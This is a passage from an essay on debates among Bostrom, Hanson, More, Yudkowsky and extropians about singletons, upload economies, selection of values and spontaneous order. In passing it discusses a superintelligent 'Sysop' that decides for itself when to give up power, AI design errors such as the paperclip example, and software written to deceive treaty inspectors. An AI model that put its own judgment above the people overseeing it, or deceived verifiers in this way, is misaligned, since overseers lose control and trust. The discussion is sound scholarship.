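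The economist Bryan Caplan explained why such a regime might last. A totalitarian state with competitors has to borrow foreign ideas or fall behind, but a global one, as Assadi quotes him, could stagnate safely, and its rulers would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threaten them. Hanson has raised a milder worry, that organisations decay as bodies and software do, and that a world government's decay would go unnoticed because it had no competitors. Both points extend More's argument that a single plan has no rivals to expose its mistakes.

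This objection came up again when Yudkowsky (2008), in *Singletons Rule OK*, defended the idea of a singleton in a public disagreement with Hanson. A commenter called Chris replied that government with absolute power was one of his deepest fears. He argued that someone would have to write the constitution, and he saw no reason to expect that person to turn down the chance to be king. He preferred a world of contending powers, even with many incidental casualties, because it would at least have periods of polycentric control, the arrangement Bell had recommended. He thought a tyrant would eventually take over a singleton, and there would then be little hope of regaining freedom.

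Yudkowsky answered that Lord Acton's saying about power and corruption "is for humans", because humans evolved to exploit high office and a designed mind need not have that tendency. He had already used this reply in December 2001, when Bradbury warned that under a Sysop people's progress would depend on "overlord(s)" granting favours. Yudkowsky (2001) objected that this pictured the Sysop as a tribal chief. He added that nobody worries a law of physics will decide to interfere with a falling rock. He then gave up trying to explain the idea to anyone, including the "Extropian Elders", and wrote that everyone should consider the Sysop Scenario junked.

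The reply about Acton is fair, but it covers only singletons run by machines. A world republic or an alliance of great powers would have human officials, and Acton's saying applies fully to them. With a machine, the worry is a design error rather than corruption. Yudkowsky's own 2004 essay gave the example of an AI trained to make people smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In 2008 one commenter said that life on Hanson's bleak frontier "sure beats being a paperclip", a reference to the thought experiment in which an AI turns everything into paperclips.

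In March 2001, a user named Jim Fehlinger asked what would happen if the Sysop went wrong in some unforeseen way, given that forever is a long time. Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty* that a friendly superintelligence would stop acting as Sysop once the role no longer served people's good, and anyone who wished could then leave. But the Sysop itself would judge when that moment had come. In a later essay, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules for the world, fades into the background, and vanishes when nobody needs it, which resembles what Marxists once expected of the state.

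In the 2008 discussion, Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he was wary of the total war that creating one might require. Yudkowsky protested that he had never mentioned war, since he thought a single project might leap ahead of everyone else. Bostrom had already acknowledged that one group trying to impose a singleton on other strong powers could be costly and dangerous, but he noted that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

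### Neighbours instead of a ruler

Some participants doubted that stopping the worst abuses requires a ruler. In the 2008 thread, a commenter called Russell considered a killer who fills a solar system with people to torture. He proposed that a hundred concerned neighbours aim star-powered weapons at the killer and threaten to fire unless he stops.

A commenter called Carl objected that if neighbours lose something by punishing the killer and gain nothing, selection will favour those who leave it to others, and after enough competition nobody will do it. Russell replied that the punishers could seize some of the killer's property, so they might profit from punishing him. Bell's bounty hunters were also meant to work for profit. But the profit depends on what the offender owns, so punishing a rich and innocent man would be just as profitable. The neighbours need an agreed rule about who deserves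 punishment.

Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know, since nobody can tell from the brightness of a distant surface whether minds are being tortured there. Russell thought a healthy society could keep verifiable accounts of roughly what everyone does with their resources. That is plausible for something as large as a solar system, but copying and running minds on private computers would be much easier to hide.

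Carl also pointed out that one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a widely shared moral code with its own means of defence. Russell answered that in that case "we are already in a singleton", and that nobody would object to keeping that feature of the world. This is a real weakness in the term, because if it covered every set of norms that people jointly enforce, Bostrom's conclusion would be hard to dispute but would require very little. The existing moral order does not meet the stricter definition, which requires control over taxes and territory and the power to defeat any challenge.

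### Coordination without a singleton

Assadi examined the question more systematically, considering three conditions that might each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. He defined a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force, so either of the other two conditions might prevent such a future without one.

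His evidence for coordination draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that people often manage shared resources without either a state or private ownership. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. They moved one place along each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good places, and they monitored the system themselves. States have also coordinated without a world government, in the agreement that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer.

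A treaty could commit both blocs to the policies that hold growth to 3 per cent, so neither would fall behind. But each would do better by secretly growing at 4 per cent. A bloc that cheated for ten years would have a little over 52 per cent of the total, so the other would have time to notice and respond. If each step of growth took a day instead of a year, it would have only ten days. Alanya's fishers could also see one another's boats, but a treaty among upload societies would need inspectors who work about as fast as uploads copy themselves and have access to the computers on which they run.

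Powers may fail to agree for two reasons that Assadi takes from the study of war. Each side may hide how strong it is, and neither can guarantee that it will keep the agreement later. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and so give it 60 per cent of the disputed land. Nothing stops it from using the strength it gains from that land to demand the rest. This problem of commitment is especially serious for eudaemonic powers, whose bargaining position would get worse with time.

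Technology might help rivals make and enforce agreements. Lie detectors could let leaders prove their intentions, and cryptography could let a state reveal one fact about its forces without revealing others. Treaty members could deposit large sums with a third party and forfeit them if they cheat, though the deposit would have to grow with the gains from cheating. Rivals could also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement automatically.

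But the rivals would need to trust each other's engineering. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked sound to expert judges reading the code but gave false results. The winning program changed the amount of data it examined so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Some futurists expect advanced AIs to avoid such problems by showing each other their code. Assadi doubted this, because AIs that resemble present-day neural networks may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. He thought it was too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

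A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had displaced others on the continents, because for thousands of years hardly anyone could reach them. If distance in space or some future technology protected every settlement like this, a slow and pleasant society could ignore its faster neighbours. The bloc that fell to 0.8 per cent in the table would keep its 2.6-million-fold increase in wealth. Eudaemonic groups might also compete as hard as everyone else until they were safe, and only then start to live as they wished. But they would have to preserve their values through a long period of not acting on them, and those values might drift.

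This condition suits the extropians best of the three, given More's hopes for scattered space habitats. But it depends on a question about weapons that Assadi considered open. It also wouldn't stop the fast growers from claiming the empty stars first.

He combined the three conditions into a rough calculation. If an evolutionary future is certain when all of them are absent, its probability is at least

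P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Somebody who gives every condition a 60 per cent chance should multiply 0.4 by itself three times and get 6.4 per cent. Even an optimist on each point therefore can't dismiss the danger. Assadi offered no estimate of his own, and the lower bound ignores the chance that humanity dies out first, which would reduce it.

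An extropian would question the assumption that an evolutionary future must follow if all three conditions are absent, since uncoordinated people often produce results they welcome. Assadi did not define an evolutionary future as bad, and he granted that the present world, largely a product of competition, contains many good things. He argued against relying on competition, however, because fitness and goodness are different properties and there is no reason to expect them to match perfectly.

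He was cautious about acting on the danger. Promoting a world government increases the risk of global tyranny, and he thought encouraging cooperation among independent states might be more promising. He also saw a problem for anyone who wants to steer evolution, since the more history has been shaped by competition rather than deliberate choice, the less we should expect from our own decision to stop that competition.

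## The view that whatever wins the competition should be accepted

Max More trusted open competition to favour minds worth having, but Bostrom did not. Robin Hanson had published a similar forecast ten years before Bostrom, but saw less to regret in it. He accepted that selection would change what people value, and thought the changed people could still have good lives. Other writers were similarly tolerant, some because they took pride in machine descendants and others because they doubted that we can judge minds we don't understand.

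### What Hanson predicted in 1994

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that people will learn to copy a brain before they learn to write software as intelligent as a person. The copies, called uploads, would then be human minds with human motives, because nobody would know how to redesign them.

His main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. A lender offers to pay for a copy's brain and body, to be repaid from the copy's wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living despite the debt. She can keep accepting such offers until contract lawyers' wages fall to the lowest level at which she thinks a copy's life is worthwhile. Even if other lawyers refuse every offer, many lose their jobs, and a large fraction of contract lawyers end up being copies of her.

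As this happens in one profession after another, low wages select people "who value life even when life is hard". Lenders speed this up by looking for candidates with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected uploads to give up "frills" but keep leisure that makes them more productive. They would also come to see the end of a copy as a minor loss, like forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hardly anyone would raise children, because copying a trained adult is far cheaper.

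This is close to Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario, and Bostrom cited the essay. But Hanson wrote that falling income would not be bad from the copied uploads' point of view. He argued that by copying themselves, they show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer self, just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. People who owned shares and declined to be copied could stop working and grow richer, as long as they accepted "leaving a rich but marginalized lineage". If voters demanded action, he preferred a tax on uploads to a ban, with the proceeds going to those who lost out. He admitted in a footnote that such a tax, counted per copy, would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

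### Whether many poor lives outweigh a few rich ones

In his 1994 essay, Hanson predicted what uploads would choose without claiming that the result would be morally better. He came closer to that claim in spring 2006, when he debated the essay with the bioethicist James Hughes on the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list. Hughes had called the upload society a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg*. Hanson protested that he had written a forecast and had tried not to hide its unpleasant parts. When Hughes pressed him, he said that creating beings with lives worth living is a moral good, "just as I appreciate others having created me". A policy that raised upload wages a great deal would do so by preventing most uploads from existing, which he considered a drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one.

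Hughes asked whether this committed Hanson to the "repugnant conclusion", the claim that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Hanson answered that it had never seemed repugnant to him. He also thought nobody should feel very confident about such questions.

Some invented numbers show how far this moral view supports the outcome he predicted. Suppose that uploads share an income of 1,000,000 units equally, that a life is just worth living on 1 unit, and that each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If each upload receives *y* units, total wellbeing is

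(1,000,000 / *y*) × ln *y*.

| Income of each upload | Number of uploads | Wellbeing of each | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 909,000 | 0.10 | 87,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 0.69 | 347,000 |
| 2.7 | 368,000 | 1.00 | 368,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2.30 | 230,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4.61 | 46,000 |

Someone who adds up wellbeing should prefer half a million uploads on 2 units to ten thousand on 100, as Hanson's view implies. But the total is highest at about 2.7 units and falls to nothing at 1, so the same person should object if competition drives incomes all the way down. (More workers would also produce more, which the fixed income ignores and which favours larger populations.)

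In the lawyer's case, wages stop falling when she no longer thinks another copy's life would be worthwhile. By her own judgement, then, the last copies have lives close to the top row of the table. Hanson expected wages to fall further, as selection favoured people content with less and less, until they reached the bare cost of staying productive. These workers might be well off by their own standards, because they could enjoy life on an income the lawyer would refuse.

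Whether we should accept whatever wins the competition depends on what selection favors. People who agree to go on living usually do so because their lives seem good to them, so their agreement is good evidence that their lives are good. It becomes poor evidence once lenders choose people for their willingness to agree. A mind that never wants to stop, however wretched it feels, will outcompete a mind that stops when life turns bad. It would also be a mistake to assume that workers selected this way must be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warned against projecting our own feelings onto them. Most of us would hate constant work without our loved ones, but they may feel differently.

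Hanson also had a practical objection to steering. Suppose that running an upload costs a dollar a year and the law sets a minimum wage of 100 dollars. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can pay a million dollars, or run 10,000 copies of himself for 10,000 dollars and hide the computers. His copies will not report him. To stop him, a government would have to inspect every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and no country could remain outside the system. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise upload wages more than tenfold. Hughes accepted that only global governance would work, as Bostrom had also concluded. They disagreed about whether the goal was worth that much control.

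### Whether Hanson has changed his mind

The race for the stars that Hanson described in 1998 involves the same kind of selection, and he has continued to write about its effect on values. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he made the prediction more extreme. Evolution has left people with a jumble of habits and desires that once happened to produce descendants. With enough further evolution, he argued, our descendants will probably know, directly and in the abstract, that they simply value having more descendants. A simple goal adapts better to varied conditions than a jumble does.

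Hanson called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew. He later added that in some stable state of competition, pursuing descendants might also happen to serve other values. But he thought the conditions for such a state would be hard to maintain, and that it might drift towards different values anyway. Bostrom's proposed singleton would maintain such conditions by force of law.

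Since 2024 Hanson has worried about a different kind of change, which he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk he gave that year at Manifest, a forecasting conference. He argued that cultures, like species, stay adapted more through selection between them than through selection within them. Over the last couple of centuries, the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war have become rarer. As a result, cultures with harmful values seldom die out and make room for others, while values keep changing inside a few large cultures. He said he was "scared, because this is a really big fundamental problem".

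His tone had also become more personal. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he describes loving the songs and stories of his culture and feeling betrayed by that culture. He wrote that he would stay loyal to his loved ones but could not stay loyal to his culture's norms and status markers.

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argued that even people with other goals should care about adaptation. Lineages with maladaptive behaviour disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs those descendants to exist. He saw two possible remedies, both of which he thought would be hard and costly. People could let natural selection shape cultures again, or they could change the system so much that something other than simple natural selection would drive culture.

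Hanson's view has therefore moved, though not towards Bostrom's. In 1994 he treated a shrinking lineage as a reasonable choice for people who preferred comfort. He now warns that maladaptive lineages vanish and thinks the problem needs a remedy. But Bostrom wants to protect present values from selection, while Hanson's first remedy would expose them to more selection. Hanson is alarmed by change that selection does not correct, but he still resists alarm at change as such. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes conversations in which Hanson presented fears of AI doom as part of a broader fear of the future and of changing values.

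He does not say what would replace selection under his second remedy, an "end of culture". If a deliberate common decision replaced it, he would be close to accepting the kind of steering Bostrom proposed.

### Children of the mind

Moravec was more cheerful about humanity being replaced. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as our offspring, who would help us for a time and then seek their own fortunes while we faded away like aged parents. But he wanted humans to be provided for, and according to Hughes, his later book *Robot* argued for extending Social Security to everyone once robots had taken over the work.

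Moravec's comparison of machines to children explains why replacement need not be a defeat, since most people hope their children will outlive and outdo them. But parents also expect their children to have lives of their own. A mother can be proud of a son who rejects her religion and moves abroad. She would feel differently about a machine that ran her business brilliantly after her death but had no experiences. Moravec's argument requires machines that have lives of their own, and calling them children assumes that they will.

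### Hagen's question

In 2004 Bostrom announced "The Future of Human Evolution" on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. One reader, Sebastian Hagen, did not want to be protected from the scenario Bostrom called All-Work-And-No-Fun. He wrote that giving himself an All-Work-And-No-Fun mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He admitted that this probably biased him, because Bostrom's policies would penalise some of his future selves. He could not see why the pleasures on Bostrom's list, such as humour, love and sport, were relevant to the value of human life.

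Hagen then asked what right people have to declare a society morally insignificant when they can understand neither the society nor objective morality, if there is such a thing. He did not think that being "decidedly unhuman" was a sufficient reason. He wanted to do whatever has objective moral relevance, and since he didn't know what that was, he wanted to apply more intelligence to finding out. He reasoned that if nothing has such relevance, his choices don't matter, so he could ignore that possibility.

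Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that the only ranking of outcomes built into physics is by probability, so a search for values in the structure of the universe would find nothing to guide anybody. He also asked what distinguishes human life from a program proving theorems, if not the activities on Bostrom's list. Most people would care about those activities even if no objective morality required it, so Hagen's reasoning is unlikely to persuade them. His reasoning also assumes that greater intelligence will discover what matters and then care about it.

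Hagen's doubt about our understanding is harder to answer. In the 1998 debate, Hal Finney pointed out that butterflies avoid people and lice live on them, though neither understands human society. He concluded that humans might predict some posthuman behaviour without following posthuman thoughts, and suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection might be an example. We may likewise need only partial knowledge of a society to judge whether it has any value. We can be confident that a dog is in pain without knowing how it experiences smells. But we recognise pain in dogs because they resemble us in body and ancestry, and a network of rented modules might resemble nothing we know.

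Hagen was right that we could mistake a society full of conscious life for an empty one. The opposite mistake is equally possible, and it would be permanent if the empty society had already displaced everyone who might notice it. This ignorance is a reason to postpone the choice until somebody understands consciousness better, but in an uncoordinated race nobody can postpone it, because those who wait fall behind.

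### What the plague example refutes

Bostrom expected some people to console themselves with the thought that fitter agents deserve the world's resources more. He asked them to imagine a doomsday plague that kills every mammal. The pathogens would have proved fitter, yet nobody would call their victory good. He conceded that few people would defend the idea openly, but he suspected that it was being disguised as respect for the "natural order".

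The plague example shows that winning does not make the winner worthy. It is much weaker against Hanson, Moravec and Hagen, because none of them relied on winning alone. Hanson pointed to lives worth living, which bacteria do not have. Moravec's machines inherit their makers' culture, which a plague does not. Hagen said that we may be unable to judge an alien society, but we can judge a plague quite easily.

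All three positions weaken when the winners are not conscious. Wilson noticed that Hagen might mean either of two changes to his own mind. He might stop wanting leisure, which would change his goals but leave him conscious, or he might remove his subjective experience altogether. Wilson thought that a person who cheerfully removed their experience without understanding the difference was a danger to everyone else, because the result would be an agent with no inner life competing for resources.

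Accepting changed values means accepting that our descendants will enjoy different things. They would still have a stake in how the future goes, and Hanson can reasonably ask why our tastes should count for more than theirs. But his moral argument depends on the value of the lives created, so it cannot justify a future in which no conscious beings are left and there are no other tastes to respect.

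In 1994 Hanson responded to doubts about whether uploads would have feelings by noting that a faithful copy must act as if it feels, so many people will believe that it does. That is plausible for a complete copy of a human brain. He also wrote that the upload era would end once people learned to split off parts of minds or merge copies, and that predictions beyond that point were especially hard. Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers scenario begins at that point. Hanson's defence therefore applies to the uploads who work without rest, but not to the modules that may later replace them.

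### Who gets to choose

Even if the winners are conscious, somebody has to decide whether present values deserve protection. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so they may limit how many uploads come into being. Wilson thought humanity's present wishes should influence which future it gets, just as a person's present wishes should influence which of their possible future selves comes about. He also thought nobody should create unfeeling competitors unless everyone affected understood the consequences and approved.

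Wilson's comparison is imperfect, because a person who plans for old age will live through it, while future uploads will be other people. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the Hanson–Hughes debate, doubted that uploads would be grateful for our restrictions, any more than plankton would be pleased to have birth control forced on them. He expected uploads to think it right to copy themselves whenever they could, and wrong for the owners of their computers to stop them. Past generations would have disapproved of much in our lives, and few of us wish they had been able to prevent it.

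Hanson's point that possible people count gives this objection its moral weight. A rule that keeps wages high shuts out uploads who would have been glad to exist. But competition shuts out eudaemonic agents, who are also possible people and would also have been glad to exist. Bostrom and Hanson both give weight to lives that may never begin, and that premise does not favour leaving competition alone. It requires comparing the lives each course would produce, including how many there would be and how good they would be for those living them.

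People today cannot avoid choosing a fitness function by leaving the current one in place. If they do, the outcome will depend on whichever rules of property, lending and copying are in force when the first uploads appear, and people alive before the uploads will have written those rules.

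## Whether spontaneous order promises that good minds will survive

Bostrom defined the Panglossian view without naming any extropian who held it. In a footnote he cited the journalist Robert Wright, who had argued in *Nonzero* (1999) that life on Earth and human history both tend towards greater complexity, and the biologist Stephen Jay Gould for the opposite opinion. Bostrom's references include Hanson's essay from *Extropy* but nothing by Max More. Extropians could therefore reply that the warning was aimed at somebody else.

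### What More expected of evolution

On a literal reading of the 1996 *Principles*, they would be right. More rejected the "Pollyanna/Dr. Pangloss variety of optimism" as a form of faith. He defined faith in a better future as confidence that an external force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems, and he did not list evolution among those forces.

Elsewhere in the same document, More described evolution much as Bostrom's Panglossian would. In his account, mindless matter slowly gave rise to instinct, then to conditioned responses, then to conscious learning, and with human thought the rate of advance "sharply accelerated". Extropians wanted to "sustain and quicken this evolutionary process" and favoured "evolution into ever higher forms". More closed his discussion of optimism with a call to advance "the wave of evolutionary progress". He also cited accelerating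 science and rising living standards and concluded that "we project continuing progress". Bostrom criticised this kind of inference from past success to future success.

More would have answered that progress continues because people work for it. But dynamic optimism is an attitude each person takes towards their own efforts, whereas the Panglossian view concerns where everybody's combined efforts lead, so somebody can hold both. A driver who leaves home earlier to beat the traffic is taking charge of his morning, but if enough drivers do it, the traffic jam starts earlier. More's remedy for passivity doesn't protect anyone against a bad result that energetic people produce together.

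More (2003) later softened some of the wording in *Principles of Extropy*. He dropped the mention of Dr Pangloss, renamed the attitude "practical optimism", and changed "higher forms" to "better forms". People could now "project and encourage" continuing progress instead of merely projecting it. He kept the reference to the wave of evolutionary progress.

Members of the extropians list had argued over the same accusation eight years before Bostrom's paper. On 27 July 1996 Tim Freeman summed up the doctrine as the claim that if things repeatedly reorganise and compete, the resulting order is likely to be "good" in some sense. Goertzel found this odd. He saw no reason to call the states that a society tends to settle into "good" until somebody defined the word. Some persistent states are bad, he wrote, like an individual's delusions. In another message he compared the assumption that markets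 settle on the best solution to Pangloss's "best of all possible worlds".

John Clark, one of the members he had accused, protested that he had called the market "NOT perfect, just the best instrument we have". Clark agreed that an infinitely wise and good ruler would do better, but said such rulers were rare. More's reply was similar. Both men defended the market as a way for people to get what they want, but neither defended Freeman's claim that competition tends to produce good things.

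Hanson also wrote that he had trouble understanding why spontaneous order was so central. By September, More had decided to remove it from the *Principles*. At least one member, who called it his favourite, regretted the decision.

### Coordination and selection

More's claim can be true while Freeman's is false, but the two are easy to confuse because extropians used the word "order" for both. More's claim is about coordination. It holds that when people trade freely under rules of property, their plans fit together and each gets more of what they already want. The argument from prices supports this well. Freeman's claim is about selection. Applied to minds, it means that when different kinds of trader multiply at different rates, the kinds that come to predominate will be those whose lives are good.

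For example, a small market might have 1,000 uploads (the numbers here are invented). Half are musicians, who want free time to play, and half are builders, who work twelve hours a day and want as many copies of themselves as they can pay for. Every upload needs six units of power and six units of repairs a day to keep running. In an hour, a musician can produce one unit of power or two of repairs, and a builder can produce two of power or one of repairs.

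An upload that did everything for itself would need nine hours a day for its upkeep. If the musicians specialise in repairs, the builders specialise in power, and they swap one unit for one, everybody needs only six hours. Each swap saves both sides time, and nobody steals or lies.

The musicians spend the time they save on music, while the builders spend theirs earning money for copies. Suppose that 600 hours of work pay for a copy and its hardware. With six spare hours a day, the builders double their number in 100 days. Repairs then become scarce because the builders outnumber the musicians who repair them. The price of a repair rises to almost two units of power, since at any higher price the builders would do their own repairs. A musician can now cover its upkeep in about four and a half hours a day, but a builder has little more than three hours a day to spare, so each further doubling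 takes up to 200 days.

| Doublings of the builders | Builders | Musicians | Musicians' share | Musician's working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 6 hours |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | about 4½ hours |
| 5 | 16,000 | 500 | 3% | about 4½ hours |
| 10 | 512,000 | 500 | 0.1% | about 4½ hours |

After ten doublings, which take at most five and a half years, only one upload in a thousand is a musician. This happens even though every trade along the way has benefited both parties and the musicians have more free time than they started with.

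The population changes because of what the uploads do with their surplus, though trade affects how large that surplus is. Without trade, the musicians would work nine hours a day, and the builders would have three hours to spare and would multiply anyway.

The 500 musicians are safe only while they own the sites where their hardware stands and nobody else can match their skill at repairs. Suppose one of them loses interest in music and starts to copy itself. Its copies work twelve hours a day, and the price of repairs falls again. If everybody also has to rent a site, the copies and the builders will bid up the rent until twelve hours of work barely covers it. A musician that stops after six hours can't pay the rent and loses its site, even though nobody has broken a rule.

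In 1991 More had described the feature of spontaneous orders that makes this possible, though he saw it as a strength. Such orders, he explained, are abstract, meaning that the order can persist while the particular things that make it up change. A language remains the same language when different people speak it. A market consists of relations between agents who have desires and beliefs and act on them, whoever they are. In this sense the market with 500 builders and the one with 512,000 are the same order. Because that order has no goal of its own, musicians and builders can each pursue theirs, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that there will still be musicians.

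### What Hayek thought evolution selects

More took his doctrine largely from Hayek, who had a theory of selection as well as a theory of prices. In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek (1988) argued that the rules of property, contract and honesty spread because groups that followed them raised more children and absorbed more outsiders. "These constraints selected us", he wrote. Hardly anyone understood why the rules worked, and most people disliked them. People learned them by imitation, which let the rules spread much faster than genes.

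Hayek claimed that without evolved traditions civilisation could not support its present population, and that abandoning them would condemn a large part of mankind to poverty and death. But he denied that whatever spreads is good. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had objected that if evolutionary ethics were sound, we ought to be indifferent to the course of evolution, since whatever happened would be best. Hayek replied that he did not think the results of selection between groups were necessarily good, any more than he thought cockroaches had moral value because they had survived so long. He didn't claim that every evolved rule helps the people who follow it, only that those who want to change an old rule should bear the burden of proof.

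In places Hayek comes surprisingly close to Bostrom. He thought Columbus had recognised at once that the people of America lived in a way more gratifying to human instincts than civilised life. He also thought that most modern occupations do little to satisfy the desire to do visible good, and he doubted that the selection of habits for feeding more people had much to do with producing happiness. He did not expect people to like the market order, or to see easily that it supplies their material comforts.

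Many critics nevertheless read Hayek as a Panglossian, and Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, collected their complaints. The philosopher John Gray took Hayek to mean that a tradition's persistence alone suggests it is useful. The sociologist Björn Halleröd thought Hayek's theory implied that every existing society is good, so Hayek would have to accept even Nazism. Whitman agreed that evolution doesn't guarantee useful traditions or good societies, but showed that Hayek had repeatedly said so himself. Hayek wrote in 1960 that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs, and in 1973 that law evolved through court decisions may contain very bad rules that legislators need to correct.

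The older quotations matter because scholars disagree about how much of *The Fatal Conceit* Hayek wrote. He fell ill in 1985, and his editor, William Bartley, prepared the book for publication. The Hayek scholar Bruce Caldwell thinks Bartley may have written it. But Hayek's earlier works contain the same disclaimers, so he certainly denied that evolution is always for the best.

Whitman also drew on biology to explain why selection doesn't produce the best possible result. Perfect adaptation would require unlimited time and an unchanging environment, and no species has either. One kind of gannet lays a single egg although it could raise two chicks, as a related gannet does in very similar conditions. Societies can get stuck in the same way. The economist Viktor Vanberg argued against Hayek that once a group has settled on a rule for coordinating its behaviour, nobody can assume that it will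 spontaneously move to a better one. On the extropians list, Clark had given the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which nearly everyone uses although it is not the most efficient layout.

This is a good defence of Hayek, but it offers no comfort to anyone worried about Bostrom's scenarios. Whitman argues that evolution often fails to maximise fitness, but Bostrom fears that it might succeed among uploads. A couple who have one child and spend their evenings at concerts reproduce less than they could, like the gannet with one egg. If copying a mind takes a day, selection comes much nearer to having the unlimited time that Whitman said it lacks, unless conditions change just as fast. Whitman added that we should not expect evolution to meet any standard independent of the forces doing the selecting, except by coincidence, and whether a life is good for the person living it is such a standard.

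Selection between rules is also gentler than selection between minds. When one of Hayek's groups loses ground, its members can adopt the successful group's rules and go on living, and their children may like music as much as anyone's. In the market of musicians and builders, no one changes from one kind to the other, and the builders' copies come to outnumber everyone else.

Hanson has questioned whether the evolutionary part of Hayek's theory supports even his economics. In *More Fatal Conceits*, he pointed out that cultural evolution also produced governments that hindered markets, and that it seems to have caused the modern interest in socialism. If surviving cultural evolution counted in favour of capitalism, it would count in favour of these too. Hanson concluded that Hayek's case for capitalism rests instead on economic theory and on the wealth of capitalist places and periods. The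 coordination claim is then the only part of Hayek's theory that an extropian can safely rely on. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* also argues that free-market morality has maladaptive tendencies and that Hayek underestimated the importance of tribal goals. If that is right, competition between groups could eliminate the rules that extropians hoped would govern it.

### Whether reason can take the reins

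Hayek did share the extropians' hostility to steering. He wrote that he always had to smile when books on evolution ended by calling on human reason to "seize the reins". He thought it contradictory to suppose that reason, which evolution had produced, could now determine its own future evolution. Bostrom took the opposite view, writing that evolution made us what we are but that "no fundamental principle stands in the way" of our learning to intervene in it.

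Bostrom is right about the logic, since the product of a process can alter the process. People do this whenever they breed dogs or use contraception. Hayek had a better argument in the same chapter, that evolution consists of adapting to events nobody could have foreseen, so no theory of evolution can let people predict and control it. This is a serious objection to the tax office that Bostrom's proposal would need. But it applies equally to optimists, who cannot promise that selection leads to minds worth having if nobody can predict where it leads. Bostrom's agnosticism is therefore the reasonable position.

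### Which principle would have to give

An extropian can accept that agnosticism without giving up much. Max More would have to withdraw his projection of continuing progress, at least as a forecast about everyone taken together. He could keep his dynamic optimism, which would even require action, since he told his readers to be willing to revise their strategies. He criticized optimists who trust that things will work out, as a musician might while watching the number of builders double every few months.

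Extropians also had reason to care about the outcome. More's 1991 essay notes that intelligence and awareness may not always go together, and that people who upload will want to be sure of having both. In 1996 he counted experience and diversity as part of extropy. The 2003 definition omits them and refers to a "living or organizational system" with intelligence, functional order, vitality and a drive to improve. A network of unfeeling modules could have high extropy by that definition, depending on what vitality means. More surely did not intend to welcome such a network, because he also described extropy as a metaphor for everything that contributes to our flourishing. But the 1996 version gives extropians a better way to explain what would be wrong with it.

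An extropian would find the remedy much harder to accept than the warning. Some measures are voluntary, such as funds that support musicians, or Bostrom's safety pacts. More's property rules would also allow a law that makes anyone who creates a copy pay its full social cost. Suppose such a law raises the price of a copy in the example from 600 hours of work to 1,200. Ten doublings would then take up to eleven years instead of five and a half, but the musicians' share would still fall to 0.1 per cent. The law delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it, as long as the builders want copies and can still afford them, and the musicians don't want any.

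To preserve the musicians' share, a law would have to limit copying or working hours, or tax builders for the musicians' benefit. Each measure would interfere with people who have harmed nobody, as More's rules define harm. He wrote in 1996 that coercion is unacceptable even for the purported "good of the whole", and Bostrom's taxes are coercion for that purpose. In 2003 More called for piecemeal reform of institutions, but he still wanted the reforms to be voluntary. He added that an open society lets people try ideas that others find mistaken or foolish.

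A cap on copying would therefore require relaxing the principle of spontaneous order, or more exactly the ban on coercion that More attached to it. It would also restrict boundless expansion, which he defined partly as the removal of political limits.

An extropian could instead keep the ban and accept the result. This position is consistent, and it is not heartless while property is secure, since the 500 musicians live better than they did at the start. But anyone who takes it has to give up the selection claim, and can no longer treat a free market among posthumans as a reason to expect a future full of minds like the musicians'.

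## Whether competition keeps many kinds of mind or only a few

The market of musicians and builders started with only two kinds of upload, and one became almost the whole population. An economy of copied and edited minds might have thousands of kinds, many of them earning a living in ways that hardly compete with one another. In November 1998, members of the extropians list argued about whether such variety would last, and their disagreement had little to do with politics.

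### The exchange of November 1998

The argument began with Yudkowsky's guess that a civilisation past the Singularity would never run the same calculation twice, at least if it wanted maximum efficiency. Separate individuals might still exist for other reasons, such as moral concerns that override efficiency. Sandberg objected that efficiency has to include robustness. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI*, quotes Sandberg's example of a widely scattered mind that needs its low-temperature skills but has left them in the outer solar system.

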